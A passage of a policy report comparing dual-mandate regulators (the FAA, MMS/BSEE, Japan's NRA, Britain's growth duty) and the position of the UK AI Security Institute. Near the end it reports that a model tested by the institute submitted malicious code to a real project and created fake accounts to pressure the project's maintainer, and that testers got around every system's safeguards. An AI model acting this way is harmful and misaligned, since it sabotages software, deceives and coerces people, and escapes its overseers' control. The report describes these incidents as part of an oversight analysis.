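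FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own staff, one of the House committee's main findings according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The agency's specialists worried that debris from a failing 737 MAX engine could cut the rudder cables, but managers accepted Boeing's design. Engineers and managers can disagree honestly, but the public learned of these disputes inside the FAA only after the crashes.

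Regulators also have good reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than outsiders can, and the FAA would need far more staff to do all their work itself. An AI regulator would probably have to rely on companies' own tests for the same reasons. The danger is in letting a company's employees decide which findings to report to the regulator.

Investigators disagreed about whether stricter certification would have helped. The FAA had approved the MAX as an amended version of an aircraft it first certified in 1967, so its review concentrated on the parts Boeing had changed. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary asked a range of experts whether full certification would have produced a safer plane, and they all said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". The House staff thought a full review might have revealed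 how MCAS would interact with the rest of the aircraft.

The staff also quoted Ronnie Gipson, an aviation lawyer, who considers the process for amended certificates a remnant of the FAA's old mandate to promote air travel. This is the most direct claim that the mandate continued to influence the FAA after it was removed, but there is little evidence for it. European regulators, who had no such mandate, also approve new versions of old aircraft, and they accepted the MAX largely based on the FAA's work.

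The 1996 reform more likely had limited effect because Congress had changed none of the things that made the FAA reluctant to confront Boeing. The agency still depended on the company's engineers, and members of Congress still wanted American aircraft certified quickly. Three weeks before the first crash, President Trump signed a law that pressed the FAA to delegate more. The agency's penalties were also small. In 2015 it settled 13 investigations of Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if the company failed to improve. The initial payment was about 0.015% of Boeing's gross profits over roughly the period of the violations, which were more than $80 billion.

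After the Indonesian crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the Ethiopian crash, China grounded the MAX within a day, but the FAA waited until most other regulators had acted. China's aviation regulator also promotes the industry, so a dual mandate does not always make a regulator slow. But Boeing was a foreign company competing with a Chinese state manufacturer, which made grounding its planes an easy decision.

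In December 2020, Congress addressed delegation directly by requiring the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and by prohibiting managers from interfering with their work. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, the FAA barred Boeing from increasing production of the aircraft. The agency could therefore refuse a favoured company something valuable under the same 1996 wording, at least when the company's failures were receiving news coverage.

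### One agency for leases, royalties and rigs

The interior secretary created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated the safety of the rigs. The revenue ran to billions of dollars a year, while the agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

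On April 20, 2010, gas from a BP well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf. The explosion killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers sealed the well. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to close the well in an emergency, had failed.

The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) found that a consultant had warned six years earlier that blowout preventers might not work in deep water, but MMS had required no changes. MMS had also accepted a BP spill plan that did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout. The plan listed walruses, which live in the Arctic, among the Gulf's marine mammals, an error that a careful reader at BP or MMS would presumably have caught.

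President Obama appointed a commission to investigate, and it reported in January 2011. It traced the immediate causes to poor decisions by BP and its contractors, but it also found that MMS had a built-in incentive to promote drilling. The commission concluded that revenue had come ahead of safety for years, under presidents of both parties. As deepwater drilling brought in more money and became more dangerous, the agency's expertise and funding fell behind. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement from the environmental group NRDC, summarises the finding as a dangerous conflict of interest between leasing and safety.

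The interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the split of MMS in May 2010. He said it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". NRDC also credits the commission with the idea, but the commission reported eight months after Salazar's order. By October 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) inspected rigs, and a separate office collected the revenue.

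The commission went further and asked Congress to create a safety agency within the department, headed by someone with technical expertise and a fixed term, so that a new president could not simply replace the director. Congress did not do so. The leasing and safety bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary and existed only because Salazar had signed an order.

### Was the combined agency to blame?

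*Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) describes a seminar on whether separating the functions of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) would have made the spill less likely. Carrigan doubted that it would have, although his comparison of 144 agencies found that regulators with several missions scored lower.

One of his reasons is that MMS had already separated some of the work. Its revenue collectors worked mostly near Denver, under different managers from the offshore staff on the Gulf coast. The agency's most notorious scandal, in which officials took gifts from oil company employees and had sexual relationships with some of them, happened in a revenue programme in Denver. It is therefore weak evidence about the people who approved BP's well.

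Carrigan also thinks MMS was doing what politicians and the public wanted. His later book chapter, *Reform in Real Time*, links the breakup to changing views of the right balance between producing oil, raising revenue and protecting the environment. The timing supports him. Obama had announced plans to open more of the coast to drilling three weeks before the explosion. In March 2010 Gallup found that Americans preferred developing energy to protecting the environment by 50% to 43%, but by late May they preferred protecting the environment by 55% to 39%. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post by a political scientist, similarly argues that when MMS issued permits quickly, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf states expected.

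The evidence from Denver seriously weakens the theory that MMS went easy on rigs to protect its revenue. The inspectors did not collect the money, and nobody has shown that the collectors influenced any particular safety decision. Salazar's separation of revenue collection from leasing and safety regulation may therefore have accomplished little.

But the same evidence does not show that combining leasing and safety was harmless. The regional office in New Orleans sold leases, approved drilling plans and supervised inspections, so one director was responsible both for getting wells drilled and for stopping dangerous ones. Misconduct also extended beyond Denver. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted gifts from the industry, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

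Carrigan's political explanation is also compatible with the case against dual mandates. Congress and the White House were rewarding MMS for oil development, the visible task in the multitask model. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure, but it might still have been harder to silence because its director could not have cited a successful lease sale as evidence of good performance.

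Other countries offer a rough comparison. Britain moved offshore safety out of its energy department in 1991, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and Norway created a separate offshore safety authority in 2004. The presidential commission found that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Separation can explain only part of that difference, because Britain and Norway also made companies demonstrate that their own safety systems would work, whereas MMS mostly checked equipment against detailed rules. Carrigan is probably right that the combined mandate did not cause the spill by itself, but his argument is much stronger on revenue than on leasing.

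### From three bodies back to two

The new safety bureau, BSEE, was slow to improve. In 2016 the GAO reported that reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses and that BSEE was still investigating incidents under procedures from before the spill. In 2021 the GAO found that the bureau generally did not require underwater inspections of active pipelines. As these audits illustrate, a new agency starts with the old one's staff, manuals and computers. The audits can't show whether an undivided MMS would have done worse.

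BSEE wrote stricter rules for blowout preventers in 2016, relaxed several of them in 2019 under a new president, and tightened some again in 2023 under the next one. The bureau was separate from the leasing staff throughout, but this did not keep its rules from changing with the presidency.

The Trump administration has reversed the most important part of the split. In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would merge BOEM and BSEE, and in July Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The new Marine Minerals Administration handles both leasing and safety, including for seabed mining. The department said the merger would improve coordination between leasing, permitting and inspections while keeping all existing protections (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *US Seeks to Streamline Offshore Management in Regulator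 Overhaul*).

This argument is reasonable in principle, and Carrigan's formal model supports it, since people who review a drilling plan may learn something useful to the inspectors. But the merger reunites leasing with safety, while revenue collection stays in its separate office, where it does little harm. Combining leasing and safety gave one director conflicting duties in the Gulf.

Staff cuts make the change more worrying. The administration proposed reducing the two bureaus' combined staff by 20% while giving them more minerals to lease. The bureaus had already lost scores of employees, according to Northey and Stevenson's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (2026). E&E News' *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* reported that Democrats in Congress asked the GAO to investigate whether the department was collapsing the "firewall" between development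 and safety. But sixteen years after the spill, most of the politicians who might have defended the split had moved on to other things. *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Huffman, reported that some members of Congress seemed not to know about the plan.

### Japan's safety agency inside the trade ministry

Japan had separated nuclear safety from promotion once before Fukushima. In 1978, after radiation leaked from the nuclear-powered ship Mutsu, the government moved safety reviews from its atomic energy commission to a new Nuclear Safety Commission. But the new commission mostly advised, and ministries kept the power to license and inspect. From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated commercial reactors as part of the trade ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

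In 2007, a team of foreign regulators visiting for the IAEA judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency and suggested that the law could make this clearer. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and a tsunami flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down because their owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not cool them.

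Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission on the Fukushima accident, which held 900 hours of hearings. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission traced the root causes more to organisations and rules than to the failings of individuals. It also found that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

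NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its electricity, but NISA did not order TEPCO to prepare for one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators made reactor owners plan for the loss of large parts of a plant. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted them.

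The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the trade ministry and had no duty to promote nuclear power, had failed in much the same way. In the early 1990s it considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and asked the electricity companies to supply reasons why this was unnecessary. NISA's place in the ministry therefore cannot fully explain the regulatory failures. Both bodies relied on the companies for expertise and feared that new requirements would help people who were suing to close existing plants. The Diet's commission warned that replacing people and renaming institutions would not be enough.

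### A regulator that kept reactors shut

In September 2012 Japan abolished both bodies and opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). It belongs to the environment ministry for administrative purposes, but its five commissioners decide cases themselves and the minister cannot instruct them. The prime minister appoints them with the Diet's consent. The law barred the NRA's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, with exceptions in the first five years. Even so, most of the first staff came from NISA.

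Parliament gave the NRA the power to apply new safety standards to existing reactors, which NISA had not been able to do. Before the accident Japan had 54 reactors. When the NRA opened, only two were running, and between September 2013 and August 2015 none were. By the end of 2024, companies had restarted 14.

The NRA has ruled against favoured companies even under governments that wanted more nuclear power. In 2021 it effectively barred TEPCO from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, because of security failures, and kept the ban in place until December 2023. In November 2024 it rejected an application to restart the Tsuruga 2 reactor because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

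Critics of strict regulation can point to the same record. While the reactors stood idle, Japan burned more imported gas and coal, which raised electricity bills and added to air pollution. Some NRA reviews took about a decade. But the NRA was responsible for only part of the delay. Courts stopped several reactors that it had approved, and governors withheld consent for others. Many reactors had stopped before the NRA existed, so a lenient regulator would have faced much of the same public opposition.

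### Who decides how long a reactor runs

In 2012 the Diet also limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible 20-year extension that required the NRA's approval. A 2023 law moved this limit from the nuclear safety statute to the electricity business statute, and the trade ministry now approves extensions. According to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, the ministry considers a reactor's contribution to a stable electricity supply and to cutting emissions, along with the company's voluntary safety improvements.

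The 60-year maximum remains, but a company can exclude time when a reactor was shut for reasons beyond its control, according to METI, the trade ministry. A reactor that opened in 1985 and lost ten years to such a shutdown could run until 2055, when it would be 70 years old. The provisions took effect on June 6, 2025, METI announced.

The NRA can still block an extension, which Argus Media notes requires its confirmation that the reactor is safe. It must also examine an ageing reactor at 30 years and at least every ten years after that. There is also a case for the change. Politicians chose the 40-year limit without much technical basis, and the NRA had said in 2020 that how long Japan should use its reactors was a question of energy policy. On this view, the ministry decides whether Japan needs an old reactor and the NRA decides whether it is safe, which is how separating promotion from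 regulation is supposed to work.

The process behind the change was less reassuring, because NRA officials met trade ministry officials privately several times in the summer of 2022, before the commissioners had publicly discussed the reform. The commissioners approved the plan four to one in February 2023. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it because no new scientific finding had prompted it and it did not make reactors safer. Outsiders had seldom seen such public dissent at NISA, but the private meetings resemble the informal contact that European lawmakers tried to prevent by banning nuclear regulators from seeking instructions.

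### Comparing the three remedies

| | American aviation | American offshore drilling | Japanese nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | New wording in the law | Three bodies in one department | A new commission under another ministry |
| Who ordered it | Congress | The interior secretary | The Diet |
| Who oversees the safety body | Transportation secretary, as before | Interior secretary, as before | Environment ministry, without power to instruct |
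| Later change | Tighter control of delegated work in 2020 | Leasing and safety reunited in 2026 | Trade ministry given decisions on extensions in 2025 |

Rewording the law was the least expensive remedy and changed the least. It can help an official who already wants to act, because opponents can no longer argue that the agency must also promote the industry. But it provides no extra staff or money, and it did nothing about the FAA's dependence on Boeing.

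Dividing MMS gave safety staff their own director and budget, but the interior secretary still controlled both leasing and safety. An earlier secretary had created the arrangement by order, so Burgum could end most of it the same way. If Congress had written the bureaus into law, as the presidential commission recommended for the safety agency, he would have needed its consent to merge them.

Japan changed the most, and the NRA has the best record of refusing companies the government favours. The change of ministry can't fully explain that record, because the Diet also gave the NRA independent commissioners and new powers over old plants. The NRA also had an advantage over both American agencies because nearly all of Japan's reactors were off when it opened. Companies had to persuade it before earning any money from them, and it could simply wait while it was undecided. The 737 MAX, by contrast,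 kept flying while the FAA hesitated. An AI testing body would be in the FAA's position if companies could release models without its approval, whichever ministry it belonged to.

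## British regulators' growth duties and the AI Security Institute

In 2015 the British Parliament told regulators in many industries to consider economic growth, roughly the reverse of the US Congress's attempt in 1996 to take promotion out of its aviation regulator's mandate. This matters for AI because Britain has no AI regulator, so existing regulators apply their own laws to it. The communications regulator, Ofcom, deals with some chatbots that harm children, and the data protection regulator deals with models trained on personal data. A separate body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the most capable models but cannot order their makers to do anything.

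### What section 108 requires

Section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015* requires anyone exercising a regulatory function that it covers to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In particular, they must consider how important it is for growth that regulators act only when needed and that any action is proportionate.

To have regard to something means to consider it and give it due weight. Parliament did not say how much weight growth should get. A regulator that did not consider growth would break the law, and a company could ask a court to overturn the regulator's decision. But a regulator would meet its duty if it considered growth, concluded that a danger to the public outweighed it, and recorded its reasons.

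The tests of need and proportionality are weaker than they sound, because the Act only requires regulators to consider how important meeting them is for growth. Ministers went further in the UK government's official guidance, *Growth Duty* (2024), and wrote that regulators must "ensure any regulatory action they take is necessary and proportionate". Many regulators already had to act proportionately under other laws, so the difference may not matter much in court, but an official who read only the guidance would think the Act limits regulators more than it does.

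The duty took effect in March 2017 and covers most national regulators, but not local councils or fire authorities, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth duty*. The law firm Ashfords counts more than fifty, including the environmental regulators, in *The regulators' growth duty*. On May 21, 2024, ministers extended the duty to Ofcom and to the energy and water regulators, Ofgem and Ofwat, but excluded the competition powers that the three share with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The duty covers investigations up to a decision to refer a case to a prosecutor, but not the conduct of criminal or civil proceedings.

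In the guidance, the UK government tells regulators that the growth duty's purpose is not to pursue growth "at the expense of necessary protections". The duty does not excuse regulators from their other duties, and they should still deal with companies that break the rules, partly because these companies take business from competitors that pay to comply. Growth means growth of the whole British economy over the medium to long term, so a regulator need not treat one company's profits as the national interest.

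Other parts of the guidance are more favourable to industry. Ministers suggest that a regulator can use the duty to choose a more innovative option that "would otherwise have been discounted". They also encourage regulators to focus on the uses of a technology instead of the technology itself. This approach works better for a hospital's diagnostic software than for a frontier model, which may be able to help hackers before anyone has chosen a use for it.

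The best argument for the duty is that it makes a safety-only regulator less overcautious. If the duty led the safety-only regulator in the earlier example to count half of a product's benefit instead of a tenth, the regulator would allow an accident risk of up to 0.5% instead of 0.1%, closer to the right limit of 1%. But the duty would not improve a regulator that already counted the full benefit and expected to escape some of the blame for accidents.

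### Finance and data protection

Parliament used stronger wording for financial regulators. Since August 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, have had a secondary objective to support the economy's growth and international competitiveness. They must advance it as far as reasonably possible while pursuing their main objectives, such as protecting consumers. The objective particularly covers the financial sector's competitiveness, which gives these regulators a reason to help the industry they oversee.

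The financial regulators' growth objective applies to general work such as writing rules, not directly to decisions about single firms. The general growth duty in section 108 is weaker, but it covers individual investigations. A summary on Mondaq, a legal news service, notes that the government's 2026 plans to strengthen the general duty do not specifically mention financial services.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the data protection regulator a weaker duty. The regulator's main objective is to secure appropriate protection for personal data and promote public trust in how organisations use it. It must also consider the desirability of promoting innovation and competition where it thinks they are relevant, along with matters such as national security and the protection of children. Because the duty covers innovation rather than growth, an AI company could cite it to defend a new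 training method that would do little for the British economy.

| | General growth duty | Financial regulators' objective | Data protection duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | In force since 2017 | In force since 2023 | Passed in 2025 |
| What the regulator must do | Consider economic growth | Advance competitiveness and growth as far as reasonably possible | Consider innovation and competition where relevant |
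| Rank beside protection | The Act gives no ranking | Secondary | Below the main objective |
| Reach into single cases | Yes, until court proceedings | Only through rules and general policy | Yes |

### Ministers press regulators on AI

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan by Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and agreed to act on its 50 recommendations. Clifford recommended that the government pay for more AI expertise at regulators and that departments include safe AI innovation in their strategic guidance to regulators. He also wanted every regulator to report publicly each year on how it had enabled growth through AI.

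In the multitask model, such an account would make promotion, but not protection, easier to observe. Parliament had already passed a requirement in 2016 for formal reports on the growth duty's effects, but ministers had not brought it into force by May 2024. Instead, the Department for Business and Trade agreed on a set of growth measures with regulators and expected them to report on their performance against these measures.

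Clifford's recommendation on sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) has led to planned legislation. He suggested that if regulators still lacked incentives to promote innovation, a central body might license AI trials that override the regulators' rules. The government later proposed an "AI Growth Lab" for such trials, and in May 2026 it announced a Regulating for Growth Bill. The law firm Pinsent Masons connects the bill's sandboxes to the Growth Lab proposal, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill*, reports that regulators could temporarily relax rules for AI testing. In September the chancellor, John Healey, promised powers to help companies test technologies "from delivery robots to medical treatments", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026).

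A sandbox can also improve safety, because a small trial may reveal faults before a product reaches everyone. Whether it does depends largely on who decides if the trial has succeeded. The government wants to be able to make successful changes permanent quickly, but a product can sell well during a six-month trial without encountering the rare conditions in which it is dangerous.

Ministers have also used methods that need no new law. In December 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and two senior colleagues wrote to a group of regulators asking for proposals to increase growth. The data protection regulator's reply included a plan for a code of practice on AI. Such a letter is only a request, but the head of a regulator knows that the ministers who sent it influence budgets and appointments.

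A month later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. The chancellor at the time, Rachel Reeves, said the government wanted someone who shared its strategic direction. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It had reached similar decisions about Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024, while Bokkerink was still chair. Ministers clearly could put pressure on the CMA, and the timing looks bad, but it is much less clear that the pressure changed this decision.

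### A chatbot case at Ofcom

Suppose Ofcom receives evidence that a companion chatbot has encouraged British teenagers to harm themselves. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for social media and search engines, so some chatbots that only hold private conversations fell outside it. Ministers promised in February 2026 to close this gap. The chatbot in this example also searches the web, so the Act covers it. Its owner earns £400 million a year worldwide, and Ofcom could fine it up to 10% of that, or £40 million.

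The company replies that age checks would cost it £5 million a year, and that it will cancel a planned London office with 200 jobs if Ofcom opens a case. Under section 108, Ofcom must consider whether action is necessary. Serious harm to children is a good reason to act, and the company's threat does not make that harm less serious.

Ofcom then has to choose between making the company keep children off the service immediately and giving it six months to add age checks. The growth duty would favour the cheaper option if both protected children equally well, but the second would let children keep using the chatbot for six months. The guidance does not allow Ofcom to accept that danger in return for an office.

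The 200 jobs would still carry some weight, but Ofcom would have to set them against the losses of competitors that already pay for age checks and the damage to parents' confidence in such products. If the company refused to comply, Ofcom could ask a court to make internet providers block the service, and the growth duty would not apply to how Ofcom argued that case.

Ofcom would probably have reached the same decision without section 108. The Communications Act 2003 already required it to act proportionately, to concentrate on cases that need action, and to consider investment and innovation. The duty could matter more in a weaker case. If Ofcom had a few complaints about each of three chatbots and enough staff to investigate only one, officials might quietly pass over the company that was planning to invest in Britain. Still, despite the duty, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social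 network X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok.

### Has the duty weakened enforcement?

Nobody appears to have traced a particular enforcement decision to the growth duty. This is only weak evidence that the duty is harmless, because regulators seldom publish their reasons for cases they never open. The NRC's reasons in the Davis-Besse case became known only through an inspector general's inquiry.

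The closest British example comes from finance. In 2024 the FCA proposed to announce more investigations before they ended. Financial firms objected, partly because they thought this would make London less competitive. They also complained, fairly, that publicity could ruin a company that had done nothing wrong. The chancellor at the time asked the FCA to think again, and it dropped the main proposal in March 2025. The growth argument was therefore part of a successful campaign against a stricter enforcement policy.

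The duty's sceptics include people who want less regulation. Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, draws on three years of developing proposals for a broader bill on regulators. Officials once tried to count the legal duties of Natural England, the conservation regulator, and gave up at 400. Former heads of Ofwat and Ofgem told Carr that they had so many duties that they could justify almost anything they wanted to do. He therefore doubts that strengthening one duty will change many decisions. His argument also suggests, though he does not dwell on it, that a regulator reluctant to confront a company can find a respectable legal reason not to among its many duties.

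Environmental groups have objected in evidence to Parliament that a growth duty can make protection look like an obstacle to the economy. The Fairness Foundation's *fair rules fair growth* focuses more on funding, arguing that deep cuts have limited regulators' ability to enforce the law. It proposes a "Fair Growth Duty" that would simplify regulators' existing duties. Consumer groups such as Which? argue that people buy new products more readily when they trust the rules, and research bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute make a similar case about AI.

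Ministers agree with much of this in the guidance, writing that protection often supports growth. The harder cases arise when the two conflict and the regulator is short of staff. While Parliament was considering the 2015 Act, ministers agreed to exempt the Equality and Human Rights Commission from the duty after concerns that it could harm the Commission's international standing as an independent body. Even a duty to consider growth can make a regulator look less independent, and the IAEA's advice on nuclear regulators reflects the same concern about public trust.

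Others think regulators still pay too little attention to growth. In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) argue that governments face constant pressure to regulate while businesses and consumers bear the cost. They cite survey figures showing that, per employee, the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as much time on compliance as medium-sized ones. If the same is true in AI, badly designed rules could protect the largest developers from new competitors. Kingman and Vadera want the government to hold the total cost of regulation flat during this parliament, which would mean offsetting any costly new AI rules with savings elsewhere.

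A House of Lords committee complained in May 2026 that regulators did not know how to balance growth against consumer and environmental protection, according to MLex's *UK regulators lack clarity on growth mandate* (2026). The Regulating for Growth Bill is meant to address this. City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda* reports that the bill would give ministers a legal power to issue "strategic steers" and define what growth means for different regulators. Affected regulators would include the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work.

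The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *kings speech 2026 briefing* (2026) includes the government's reply to critics that "This legislation is not about deregulation." Ministers promise that regulators will remain operationally independent and put their core duties first. Whether regulators do so may depend on how ministers use the steers. European nuclear law draws the line between general policy and instructions about a particular plant. By that standard, a British steer to answer AI companies promptly would count as general policy, but one issued while a regulator was considering a particular company's data centre might count as an instruction about that case.

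### AISI becomes a security institute

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government said from the start that it was not a regulator. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The government presented this work as a way to "unleash growth", and at the same time announced an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models in public services.

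AISI's work narrowed with its new name, but it continued to test whether frontier models could help people make weapons and whether developers might lose control of them. Kyle's announcement is better evidence about AISI's position than the name change, because his department, DSIT, was responsible for testing Anthropic's models while also negotiating to use them.

The government's July 2025 agreement with OpenAI combined promotion and safety work more directly. It covered possible investment in data centres, the use of AI in public services, and the exchange of technical information with AISI. A December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind also covered public services and research with AISI. Neither agreement was legally binding. A company that disliked one of AISI's reports could therefore cooperate less on the rest of its agreement, and DSIT's officials would have known this when they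 discussed what to publish. No evidence has emerged that a company did so, but the AEC's regulators faced the same risk when their agency was also trying to attract investors.

### What AISI has seen and published

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Developers have a reason to cooperate because AISI's experts test their models for free. AISI also has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, so it can hire people who understand the models.

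But no law obliges a developer to give AISI a model, so Britain's safety tests have come to depend on the goodwill of companies and of a foreign government. Time magazine reported in August 2025 that Google had given AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a safety commitment. A more serious problem arose in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models after "work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

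AISI's record on publication is better than its position would suggest. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested, a finding that developers could hardly use as an advertisement. In May 2026 it published evidence more useful to them for that purpose, that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024.

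The most striking example is an accident in one of AISI's own tests. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had left the model connected to the internet with its cyber safeguards switched off. In September the AI minister told Parliament that AISI was among the organisations that had reported such incidents (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In October AISI published an investigation that named the model and described its actions, embarrassing both Anthropic and itself.

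AISI also wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 about the growing risks of AI. It warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody could reliably show they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning was uncomfortable for a government that wants more investment in AI, but the prime minister had asked AISI to publish the letter, and it supported his campaign for an international agreement. AISI has yet to show publicly that it can release a finding that ministers want to keep quiet.

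### A move to the centre of government

AISI was part of DSIT, the ministry that courted AI companies, until Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the business department took over emerging technologies and AI adoption in the economy, while the culture department took over all government oversight of Ofcom.

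This separated AISI from some of the government's promotional work. If its testers clashed with officials seeking investment, the two sides would now be in different departments, and their ministers could debate the matter in cabinet. But the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the work of spreading AI through the civil service. It contains a new AI Taskforce, whose job includes pursuing AI's opportunities for growth. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

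Leung's two roles could help safety, because someone who knows the test results can warn the people writing the strategy. But the roles could make it awkward for AISI to criticise a strategy that she helped to shape. The move also put AISI in the department that leads the government's own adoption of AI, which creates the kind of conflict with users of a technology that the nuclear treaty's rule covers. A damaging report on a model could disrupt the plans of AISI's colleagues there.

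According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham has since created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs and which covers both opportunities and safety. This gives AISI quick access to the person who can settle a dispute, and the November letter suggests that he listens. He has also promised another £500 million for measures that include testing frontier AI and protecting schools and hospitals from cyberattacks. But AISI has no statute of its own to protect this position, so Burnham's successor could move it, as Burnham did in his first week.

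Some of AISI's supporters want to give it a promotional role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British companies that test AI products, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This would be less of a conflict of interest than promoting AI developers, because testing companies benefit from high safety standards. But their customers would often be the developers whose models they judge, and AISI might hesitate to expose failings at a British testing company it had helped. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the government would have to deliberately widen AISI's mandate.

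### Legal powers for AISI

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said that a new law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. Two years later the government had still not introduced such a law.

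Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee renewed the demand in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). They praised AISI but found ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims or stop a release. They pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". A voluntary system is therefore weakest when testers and developers disagree, which is when a regulator is needed.

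The committee sees safety and growth as compatible. It argues that Britain will benefit from AI only if people trust it enough to use it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It also wants the government, answering to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. AISI could then have strong powers to obtain models and evidence without having the final say on every release. This arrangement would be consistent with the argument for opposed advocates, as long as ministers had to explain in public any decision to reject AISI's advice.

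Ministers have taken different positions on AI legislation. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents. On November 30 Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, but announced no power to require either. On December 6 Reynolds, who is business secretary again, rejected a British AI law in a BBC interview. He argued that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

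Reynolds has a point, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and could release their models elsewhere if British law were too troublesome. British companies would then lose a useful product, and hospitals and banks might lose tools for defending themselves against hackers. But the danger depends on what the law requires. A duty to report serious incidents would probably not drive a large developer away, while a long approval process might. Avoiding legislation doesn't guarantee access either, as AISI learned when the White House intervened in September.

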